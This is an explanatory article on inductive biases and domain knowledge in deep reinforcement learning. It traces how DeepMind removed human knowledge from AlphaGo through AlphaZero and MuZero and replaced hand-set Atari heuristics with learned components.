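# Removing built-in knowledge from deep reinforcement learning systems: what DeepMind's work shows

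## What is an inductive bias in a reinforcement learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given correct answers to copy. The program acts, receives a numerical reward from time to time, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns raw input, such as a screen image, into decisions. The network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, made the field famous in the 2010s with programs that learned Atari video games and beat the world's strongest Go players.

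The designers of those programs supplied game rules, simplified the screen images, adjusted the rewards to a convenient size and chose many numerical settings by hand. Each of these choices is an inductive bias, which is anything in a learning system, other than the data, that makes it favour some solutions over others. An inductive bias is also domain knowledge when it is a fact or setting that people put in because it suits one task or family of tasks. From 2017 on, DeepMind researchers removed many such parts, or let the system learn them, and measured the effect on performance.

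### How an agent learns

The program goes by the name of agent, and whatever it acts on (a game, a simulated robot) is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as one frame of a video game, chooses an action and gets back a reward, which may well be zero. Its rule for choosing is the policy, π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

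Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching the reward sooner. The agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and only 20 at 0.95. Many tasks end by themselves, and people score them by the undiscounted total reward. Designers usually set γ below 1 anyway, because a short horizon makes learning easier, so the agent maximises a different quantity from the one they care about.

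A value function V(s) predicts the return from situation s. The agent could learn it by playing to the end and comparing the prediction with what came, but such totals vary a great deal from one game to the next. Temporal-difference learning corrects the prediction after every step instead:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Suppose the agent predicts 5, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a situation for which it predicts 6. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is 1.4 higher than the old prediction. With a step size α of 0.1, the agent raises the old prediction to 5.14. Correcting one prediction using a later one is called bootstrapping.

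An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. The critic's prediction is the standard against which the actor's choices count as good or bad:

θ ← θ + β [Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ − V(Sₜ)] ∇ log π(Aₜ|Sₜ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and β for another step size. Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return as estimated from n real rewards plus the critic's prediction for everything after them. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. If the critic predicted 5, an estimate of 8 makes that action more probable and an estimate of 3 makes it less probable. This method is usually called advantage actor-critic, or A2C. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) used it for all their experiments in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Like most users of A2C, they added a term that rewards the policy for staying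 somewhat random. They gave that term a weight of 0.01 and the critic's error a weight of 0.5, though the theory doesn't determine either number.

### Why no learner can do without one

Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) gives the classic definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from agreement with the examples. Gordon and desJardins widened the definition in 1995, and the term is still used loosely. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026), for instance, treats an inductive bias as a constraint on the space that a system searches, but notes that earlier papers differ on exactly what the term means.

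An inductive bias can be a preference as well as a constraint. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, separates hard biases, which rule solutions out, from soft ones, which only rank them. For example, someone fitting a curve to data could impose a hard bias by forbidding anything more complicated than a parabola. They could instead use a soft bias, allowing a polynomial of degree 15 but adding a penalty that grows with each higher power, so that the fit uses the complicated terms only when the data require them. In Wilson's tests, the penalised polynomial matched or outperformed the rigid alternatives on both small and large data sets.

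Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a bowl of oatmeal to explain why a learner needs a bias. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction rule specifies a guess for each of the seven records it might face (one empty, two of a single day, four of two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. No rule can have the same pattern of hits and misses in two different histories, because on the first day the histories differ, it makes the same guess in both and is right in only one. Each rule therefore produces all eight possible patterns, one without a mistake, three with one mistake, three with two, and one with three. Across the eight histories, every rule has an average error of exactly one half, including "same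 as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday".

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, known as the "no free lunch" theorems. They show that if all possible problems are equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases they have not yet seen. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats this assumption as a mathematical tool for showing that good performance comes from a match between the algorithm and the problems it meets. He does not recommend believing that the world is like this. The theorems cover prediction and search, and reinforcement learning is not quite either. Still, an agent that has played a thousand games of Breakout has seen only a small fraction of the possible screens, so, like the oatmeal eater, it has to guess about what it has not seen.

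Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that the theorems are not a reason to tailor a learner to each problem, although people often cite them as one. A data set drawn at random from all possible ones is almost certainly noise that no program can compress, whereas real data sets compress well, and neural networks are biased towards the simple patterns that make them compressible. They fed tables about advertising clicks and airline delays to networks designed for photographs, and could still derive guarantees that the networks would do better than chance on new cases. One flexible learner biased towards simple patterns might therefore work in many domains. Wolpert had already objected that earlier arguments from compressibility merely assume one particular distribution of problems. He is right,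 but this does little to weaken Goldblum and colleagues' argument, because they agree that simplicity is an assumption about the world and give evidence that it is a good one.

A designer cannot remove all bias from a reinforcement learning system, but can replace narrow assumptions (Atari screens flicker, so the system should combine several frames) with broad ones (simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones).

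### Where the biases sit

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms are generic procedures that take two inputs, the data and the assumptions the user picks. A reinforcement learning system is similar, except that its assumptions are spread across different parts of the system. Hessel and colleagues concentrated on two of these parts, the agent's objective and its interface to the environment, but a fuller list has seven.

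| Where the bias sits | Example | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records of expert Go games for the program to imitate | Good play resembles human play |
| Objective | Treating the loss of one life in an Atari game as the end of the game | Nothing after that point matters to the present decision |
| Interface to the environment | Shrinking each Atari frame from 210 × 160 pixels in colour to 84 × 84 in grey | Colour and fine detail carry little information |
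| Network architecture | Convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image | A shape means the same thing wherever it appears |
| Model of the environment | The rules of chess, written into a planning program | People know the rules, and the rules stay put |
| Update rule | The temporal-difference formula | The present situation holds all that is needed to predict what comes next |
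| Tuned settings | A step size of 0.001, kept because it worked before | The new task resembles the old ones |

The expert games in the top row are data, so they fit awkwardly with a definition that excludes data. The bias lies in the designer's decision to supply them. Hessel and colleagues count training on human games among the Go-specific aids in the early AlphaGo program, along with hand-made features and the use of the board's symmetries.

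The biases in the table also differ in how easy they are to notice. Anyone who reads the code will find the rules of chess in it. A step size of 0.001 looks like a neutral technical detail, but it may have been chosen after a long search on one benchmark. If so, it carries information about that benchmark, just as a hand-made feature would.

### What it means to remove one

A researcher can remove a built-in part by deleting it, letting the system learn it during training (which makes it an adaptive component), or replacing it with another fixed part that assumes less about the task. Published work tends to call all three "removal", but their results can support opposite conclusions.

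A toy problem from Hessel and colleagues illustrates the difference. The agent starts in the middle of a row of nine positions, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. A step to the left gives a reward of -1. A step to the right gives a reward that grows with the distance from the left end, and reaching the right end gives a bonus of 9. The hand-set part here is the discount factor, and after 5,000 steps of training the best fixed values were between 0.5 and 0.9.

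Removing the discount means setting γ to 1, so that the agent maximises the undiscounted total reward on which people would judge it. This lowered performance. A generic value chosen without regard to the task, such as 0.95, also did badly. When the researchers started an agent at 0.95 and let it adjust the discount as it learned, it lowered the value and did about as well as the best hand-tuned agent.

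Deleting the discount showed that the system needs discounting, but replacing it with a learned one showed that a person doesn't have to set it. Deleting a component tests whether the system needs its function at all, while replacing it with a learned version tests whether that function requires human knowledge. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, argued in 2019 that general methods can take over from human knowledge. Deletion experiments provide very little evidence about such claims, though people do interpret them that way.

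A more general fixed part does not always do as badly as it did on the nine positions. Convolution is a hard bias. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with most of the connections deleted and the rest forced to share values. Wilson describes a softer design, called residual pathway priors, that favours such a structure without enforcing it. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, a network with only a preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as one with the symmetry built in. Where the symmetry held only roughly, or not at all, the softer network did much better.

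A learned part also brings its own assumptions. In the Atari version of the self-adjusting discount, Hessel and colleagues fixed the step size of the adjustment at 0.001. A person now chooses the step size instead of the discount. That is progress if one step size works for many tasks that each used to need their own discount. Only experiments on many tasks can show whether it does.

### Generality, performance and the cost of tuning

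Hessel and colleagues share the usual view that inductive biases involve a trade-off, in which strong biases make learning faster on the tasks they fit and weak ones let the same system work on more tasks. The reasoning is that an agent that already has the right structure doesn't have to learn it from experience, but the same structure hinders the agent wherever it is wrong.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly for built-in structure in *Exactness at Inference*. In their account, a model is reliable outside its training data only if it computes the same thing as the process that generated the data. Built-in symmetries and similar devices achieve this only where a person has chosen the right structure. Rocha and colleagues want architectures that find such structure unaided, and they think scale alone will not achieve this. Wilson is more hopeful about flexible models with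 soft preferences, and the molecule results give him some support. But those results concern symmetries that a designer had already thought of and given to the network as a preference, so they do not really answer Rocha and colleagues.

The trade-off between generality and performance is only a tendency. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the history of game programs as a move from methods that depend on knowledge of one game to self-learning methods, with playing strength rising along the way. AlphaZero, which dropped AlphaGo's Go-specific parts, played Go better and could also learn chess and shogi. A bias can reduce both generality and performance if it is a poor one, or if the system can now learn something better.

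The trade-off is hard to assess because results tables leave out most of the work involved. Someone has to acquire the domain knowledge or search for good settings, and later teams reuse those settings without repeating that work. Hessel and colleagues are unusually open about their own tuning. They chose the step size from three candidates and the weight on randomness from two, and took the critic setting of 0.5 from earlier papers without testing it. They kept the tuning this light partly because of the computation required. To evaluate one version of the agent, they trained it on 57 games with 8 random starting points each. Those 456 runs, at 200 million frames each, took about 91 billion frames in total. Testing each further candidate for a single setting would require the same number again.

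The designer also can't tune the settings one at a time. Atari agents commonly repeat each chosen action for four frames, so a discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 decisions, or 400 frames. Without the repeats, the same discount covers only 100 frames, and restoring the 400-frame horizon requires a discount of 0.9975. The higher discount makes the returns larger, so the old step size no longer suits them.

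Hessel and colleagues also mention a subtler problem. When a heavily tuned agent fails on a new task, nobody can tell whether the tuning was wrong for that task or the underlying learning algorithm was weak.

### The benchmarks and scales

Most of the evidence comes from Atari games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced the standard software for it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), and the usual test set has 57 games. Their raw scores are not comparable, since a good result is about 30 points in Breakout and tens of thousands in Private Eye. Researchers therefore convert them to human-normalised scores, for which *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) gives the formula

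Z = 100 × (x − r) / (h − r)

where x is the agent's score, r that of random play and h that of a human tester. In Breakout, according to the list in *Atari-5* (2022), random play brings 1.72 points and the human 30.5. An agent with 100 points thus gets 100 × 98.28 / 28.78, or 341%.

The scale has quirks that affect averages. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play scores −18.55 and the human scores −16.4. Because that gap is only about two points, an agent that ties its opponent, scoring 0, gets 863%. In Private Eye, the human scored 69,571, so an agent that scores 5,000 gets 7%. A few games like Double Dunk can greatly raise the mean over all 57 games. They affect the median less, but the median is just the score of the 29th-best game, and it would stay the same if the scores on the 28 games above it all doubled. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that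 a team can raise its median by tuning for the games near the middle.

The "human" baseline also calls for some caution. Bellemare and colleagues warned at the outset that people often play for reasons other than the score and bring prior knowledge that a general-purpose agent lacks. The reference scores come from one professional tester in DeepMind's early Atari work, so 100% doesn't measure how well people can play. Researchers have kept these scores fixed, which makes results comparable across a decade, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them.

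The standard measure of playing strength in board games is Elo, a rating that depends only on the results of games between players. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player is expected to take a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points from their games, which is 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. Elo has no natural zero, so ratings from two separate pools of players can't be compared unless some players have competed in both.

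The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated physical tasks in which the agent moves a body by setting continuous values instead of pressing buttons. Hessel and colleagues used 28 of them. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and total rewards are of similar size across tasks, so scores can be averaged directly, without human scores as a reference. Observations are short lists of numbers, so there are no images to shrink or convert to greyscale, and rewards are added up without discounting. Settings that succeed because of Atari's peculiarities have no particular reason to work on these tasks.

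## What human knowledge was removed between AlphaGo and MuZero, and did play get worse?

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, about ten years earlier than experts had expected, as Plaat recalls. It relied on human Go knowledge at almost every stage. Between 2017 and 2019 DeepMind built three successors, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, each with less built-in knowledge than the one before. Play did not get worse in the published board-game comparisons, where the newer program matched or beat the older one. These results are good evidence that strong play doesn't require the human knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that removing it made the programs stronger, because the neural networks, the amount of training and the hardware changed too.

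### What AlphaGo started from

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its first network learned to imitate human players from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games on an internet Go server. A copy of that network then learned to win more often by playing against earlier versions of itself. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game.

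The input to AlphaGo's networks was a stack of 48 grids, each the size of the board. Some grids showed where the stones were, but many held quantities that Go players care about, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones or the number of stones a move would capture. Two recorded whether a move would win or escape a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board.

AlphaGo judged a position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a fast game played to the end by a much simpler policy. This policy recognised small patterns of stones. Its designers fitted the pattern weights to 8 million positions from human games and added a few hand-written features.

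AlphaGo played better with both the rollouts and the hand-made features. Without rollouts, its rating fell from 2,890 to 2,177 Elo. A network given only the stones and the recent moves won just 34% of games against one given all 48 grids when both guided AlphaGo's search, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. The two networks were almost equally good at predicting human moves, with 54.7% and 55.4% correct. AlphaGo's successors therefore needed replacements for both the rollouts and the features.

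### How AlphaZero learns

The replacement was a training loop that first appeared in AlphaGo Zero and that AlphaZero uses with small changes. It starts with a neural network that takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is the expected result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters θ start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

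The program does not play straight from p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones more often. For every move a from a position s in the tree, the search records how often it has tried the move, N(s,a), the average value it found, Q(s,a), and the probability the network gave it, P(s,a). Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

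Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds that position and runs the network on it once. It then averages the resulting v into Q for every move along the path.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from some position. The move with the highest P, 0.6, has an average value of 0.50 after 80 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.57. Another move has P = 0.1 and an average of 0.45 after 4 visits, so it scores 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.65. The next simulation tries this second move because its score is higher. If the results are good, the move's average rises and the search returns to it. Otherwise, its bonus shrinks with each visit until the search switches to other moves.

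In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it takes account of positions further down the tree. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it skipped the search and played the move to which its network gave the highest probability.

The program chooses a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores every position with its π and z, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

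l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the player to move went on to win and the network had predicted 0.2, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's probabilities and those of the search. If the search split its visits 70 to 30 between two moves and the network gave each a probability of 0.5, the term is 0.69. It would reach its minimum of 0.61 if the network also said 70 to 30. The last term keeps the parameters small, which helps to prevent the network from memorising its training games. (The c here is a different constant from the one in the search.)

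The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which produces better targets for further training. This loop uses no human games and relies instead on the rules of the game, which determine the position each move leads to and who has won.

### The removals in order

| System | What DeepMind removed | What replaced it | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made features, rollouts | Self-play from random parameters; a grid input of stones only; the network's own value prediction | All the rules, the grid shape of the board, Go's symmetries, search settings tuned on Go |
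| AlphaZero (2017–18) | Go's symmetries, tuning for each game | More self-play; nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi | All the rules, grid encodings of board and moves, exploration noise matched to the number of legal moves, a limit on game length |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules inside the search | A learned model that predicts reward, value and policy | Legal moves in the current position, encodings of board and moves; on Atari, a fixed action repeat and discount |

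*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the removals in the first row. AlphaGo Zero's input had 17 grids. Sixteen showed where each player's stones stood in the current position and the seven before it, and one showed whose turn it was. The program needs the history because Go forbids repeating a position. The paper also lists the built-in knowledge that remained, although DeepMind calls this kind of training *tabula rasa*, or "blank slate". The search used perfect knowledge of the rules and a formal scoring method, the network had the board's grid structure built in, and both training and search used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing. The designers also tuned the search settings automatically for strength in self-play.

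In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, using 4 TPUs (Google's specialised chips) against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

A second AlphaGo Zero run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the resulting program had a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a 100-game match.

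AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of the knowledge that people had previously supplied. It found standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early. AlphaGo had input grids for ladders, and removing them apparently delayed AlphaGo Zero's learning but did not prevent it.

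### Separating the network from the human knowledge

The 100–0 result does not isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a much better network. AlphaGo Lee used two networks, one for moves and one for values, each with 12 convolutional layers. AlphaGo Zero used a single residual network with two outputs. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes deep networks easier to train. The main part of the smaller AlphaGo Zero network had 39 layers.

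Silver and colleagues measured what the new design contributed by training four versions, which used either two separate networks or one combined network, with either plain or residual layers. All four learned from the same 2 million AlphaGo Zero games with the same loss, and played using AlphaGo Zero's search. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more.

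A 1,200-point Elo lead gives an expected score of 99.9%, so the new architecture alone could account for almost all of the 100–0 result. This is only a rough inference, because all four networks learned from AlphaGo Zero's games and AlphaGo Lee did not. Still, the match does not prove that human games were holding AlphaGo back, because the architecture is a very large alternative cause. Humans chose the residual design, but it came from image recognition and contains no knowledge of Go.

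A second experiment kept the architecture fixed and changed the source of the training data. The researchers trained the same kind of network to predict the moves in the human games from the Go server. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professional players' moves, with 54.3% right against 49.0%. The self-taught network predicted the winners of those professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (A sentence in the paper's main text has this the other way round, but the table of results is clear.)

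This is the cleanest evidence on human data in the AlphaGo Zero paper, but its scope is narrow. The human-trained network learned only by imitation, whereas AlphaGo started with imitation and then improved through self-play. The human-trained network also learned from the single move that a person had played, while the self-play network learned from probabilities produced by 1,600 simulations. The experiment shows that training through self-play with search works better than training on records of human games, but not whether a program that starts with human games and continues with self-play would end up weaker than one trained only through self-play.

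Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. According to the Methods section, Master had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 Elo points implies an expected score of 87%, close to its 89–11 win in their match. Because AlphaGo Zero lacked all three, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

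It is also unclear whether the two programs had equal resources. The paper describes the architecture in two sizes, with 20 and 40 residual blocks, but doesn't specify which AlphaGo Master used. The AlphaGo Zero that beat it had 40, and DeepMind had retuned the search settings for that larger network. The paper doesn't give AlphaGo Master's training time either, though there is a hint in a footnote to the first AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The footnote gives the training time for both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as 100 times the 8 hours AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee. That is about 33 days, reasonably close to AlphaGo Zero's 40.

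Training times were therefore probably similar, but network sizes may not have been. If AlphaGo Master had 20 blocks, AlphaGo Zero's larger network could explain some or all of the gap. Silver and colleagues suggest that expert data may limit how well a program can play. The match is consistent with this but cannot prove it. It does show that a program without any of the three kinds of knowledge could beat the strongest program that had them.

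### Removing symmetry and tuning

AlphaZero removed assumptions that AlphaGo Zero had kept because they were true of Go. Rotating and reflecting a Go board gives eight equivalent versions of each position. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight and picked one at random whenever the search evaluated a position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward and castling differs on the two sides, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero also allowed for draws, and it dropped the requirement that a new network win 55% of its games against the previous best before generating training data.

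*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final account by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise and the schedule for reducing the step size. Most of these settings came from AlphaGo Zero, where DeepMind had tuned them on Go. The lack of retuning is therefore more impressive for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, than for Go.

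In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 78 Elo points. Its opponent was the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which was much weaker than the 40-day version. Both programs had trained for 700,000 steps, but each of AlphaZero's steps used 4,096 positions, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero's. In the 2017 version of the experiment, where AlphaZero won 60 games out of 100, it had played 21 million training games to AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, although with half as many simulations per move.

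So AlphaZero recovered the strength that symmetry had provided, but it needed more games to do so. The symmetry assumption was exactly right for Go, and comparing only final strength misses most of the harm from removing it. The computation saved by built-in knowledge can matter a great deal to a team with less computing power than DeepMind, which used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program that combined some Go-specific features with more general improvements, overtook an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation.

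AlphaZero's chess opponent was Stockfish, winner of the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish combined features written by its designers, such as king safety and pawn structure, with a search that used many chess-specific shortcuts. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Counting draws as half a point, it scored 57%, a lead of about 50 Elo points, which is smaller than you might expect from the ratio of wins to losses.

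An earlier match of 100 games had ended with 28 wins for AlphaZero and 72 draws. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, people criticised that match's playing conditions, and AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage. For the 1,000-game match, DeepMind replaced the limit of one minute per move with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong library of openings. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

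These matches show that a general method could beat the best specialised programs of the time. But AlphaZero and Stockfish had almost nothing in common, so the matches aren't ablations and don't show how much Stockfish's hand-written chess knowledge helped or hurt it. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and examined about 60 million positions per second, while AlphaZero ran on 4 TPUs and examined 60,000.

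AlphaZero still received a good deal of information about each game. Its search used the rules to work out the position after each move, when the game was over and who had won, and the program set the probability of every illegal move to zero. Its chess input recorded castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. Designers also chose how to represent moves. In chess, the network's output had 73 grids, which covered every direction and distance a queen can travel, the eight knight moves, and pawn promotions to pieces other than a queen. When Silver and colleagues replaced these grids with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost identical.

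### Taking the rules out of the search

AlphaZero can plan only because it has a perfect simulator of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned one. The resulting program, MuZero, uses three functions, all of them parts of one neural network:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)  
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)  
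pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far (board positions or screen images) into a hidden state s⁰, a set of numbers that only the network uses. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function f predicts move probabilities and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board position. The tree search works much as before, except that it moves between hidden states instead of board positions.

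To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has already played and feeds the actions into g, one at a time, for five steps. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened: the reward with the reward received, the value with the later result, and the policy with the probabilities that the search produced at that point. The loss doesn't require the hidden state to look like a board or a screen. The hidden state can leave out details that don't affect reward, value or policy, so the model doesn't have to predict every pixel.

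AlphaZero had used the rules in three places inside its search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced each of them:

- **Where a move leads.** The function g predicts the next hidden state, with no simulator to correct it.
- **Which moves are legal.** MuZero receives the list of legal moves for the actual current position and excludes all others there. Deeper in the tree it has no such list and may consider illegal moves. In practice the network soon stops suggesting them, because they never occur in the games it learns from.
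- **When the game is over.** The search does not stop at a finished game. It can continue past the end, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value from then on.

MuZero therefore still relied on the rules in some ways. The game environment enforced them during self-play and supplied the result, and the program learned its model from those games. The designers also supplied game-specific encodings of moves. For chess, they extended the input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. They presumably chose 100 because chess has a rule that ends the game after 50 moves by each side without progress.

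MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both using 800 simulations per move. MuZero used 16 residual blocks per evaluation, compared with AlphaZero's 20. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with searches of up to 10 seconds its learned model still let it play as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator. This removal has the clearest result of them all because the game, the search and the general type of network stayed nearly the same while the source of the predictions changed.

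### MuZero on Atari

The learned model also let the same method play Atari games, which AlphaZero could not search because it had no rules for them. There was no earlier version with built-in rules to compare against, so the main baseline was R2D2, an agent that learns without planning.

| Agent | Frames of experience per game | Median human-normalised score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
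| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. Another version, MuZero Reanalyze, learns more from each game by repeating the search on old games with its latest network. It had a hundredth of the standard version's experience, and its median score was well above the 431% of LASER, the best earlier agent without planning at that amount of experience.

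Despite its very high median scores, MuZero learned nothing useful in some games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 and R2D2 scored 2,061. It also scored 0 in Pitfall and 0.4 in Venture, and it did worse than random play in Skiing. Dropping the rules does not alone explain these failures, since R2D2 had no rules either.

MuZero replaced one hand-set quantity on Atari with an adaptive one. The search formula adds a value to a bonus based on probabilities, so the two have to be on similar scales. In Go the value always lies in a known range, but Atari scores differ widely from game to game. Supplying the highest possible score for each game would have solved the problem but added domain knowledge. MuZero instead rescales values using the smallest and largest ones found so far in the current search tree.

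Other settings stayed fixed. People had chosen in advance a formula that compressed the values and rewards the network learned, turning 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into about 109. The input was the last 32 frames, resized to 96 × 96 pixels but kept in colour, and the last 32 actions. MuZero searched only on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action in between, as earlier Atari agents had done. Its designers copied its discount factor, 0.997, from R2D2. This gives a horizon of about 333 decisions, or 1,330 frames, in every game.

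## How can hand-set parts of an Atari agent be replaced by learned ones?

On Atari, MuZero still repeated each action for a fixed number of frames and used one discount for every game. Atari agents adopted both practices from DQN (deep Q-network), the DeepMind agent that in 2015 learned dozens of Atari games from the screen with a single set of settings. DQN predicts a return for each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest prediction. The same settings worked across games partly because DQN's designers had made the games more alike by clipping the rewards, fixing the discount, repeating each action for four frames, shrinking and stacking the images, and ending a training episode whenever the player lost a life.

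Most of these heuristics are still in use. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) lists the current defaults as four action repeats and four stacked frames. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), who rewrote Atari games to run fast on graphics chips in *JAXtari*, also trained their standard agents on small grey images. In 2019, Hessel and colleagues replaced four of the five heuristics with learned parts and dropped the fifth.

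| Hand-set part | What it does for learning | Replacement in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 | Keeps updates similar in size across games | PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets |
| Fixed discount factor, often 0.99 | Gives a short horizon, which makes returns easier to predict | A discount that the agent adjusts by meta-gradient |
| Each action repeated for 4 frames | Saves computation and makes exploration less jittery | A second policy that chooses how long to repeat |
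| Four grey 84 × 84 frames as input | Reduces the input, shows motion and hides flicker | A recurrent network fed with raw colour frames |
| Loss of a life ends the episode | Makes losing a life costly | None; the agent ignores the number of lives |

### How clipping changes the goal

In Pong every reward is −1, 0 or 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. Actor-critic updates grow in proportion to the return, so a step size that suits Pong is far too large for Ms. Pac-Man, and one that suits Ms. Pac-Man makes learning in Pong extremely slow. Some early agents divided every reward by the first non-zero reward they received (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*), while DQN clipped rewards.

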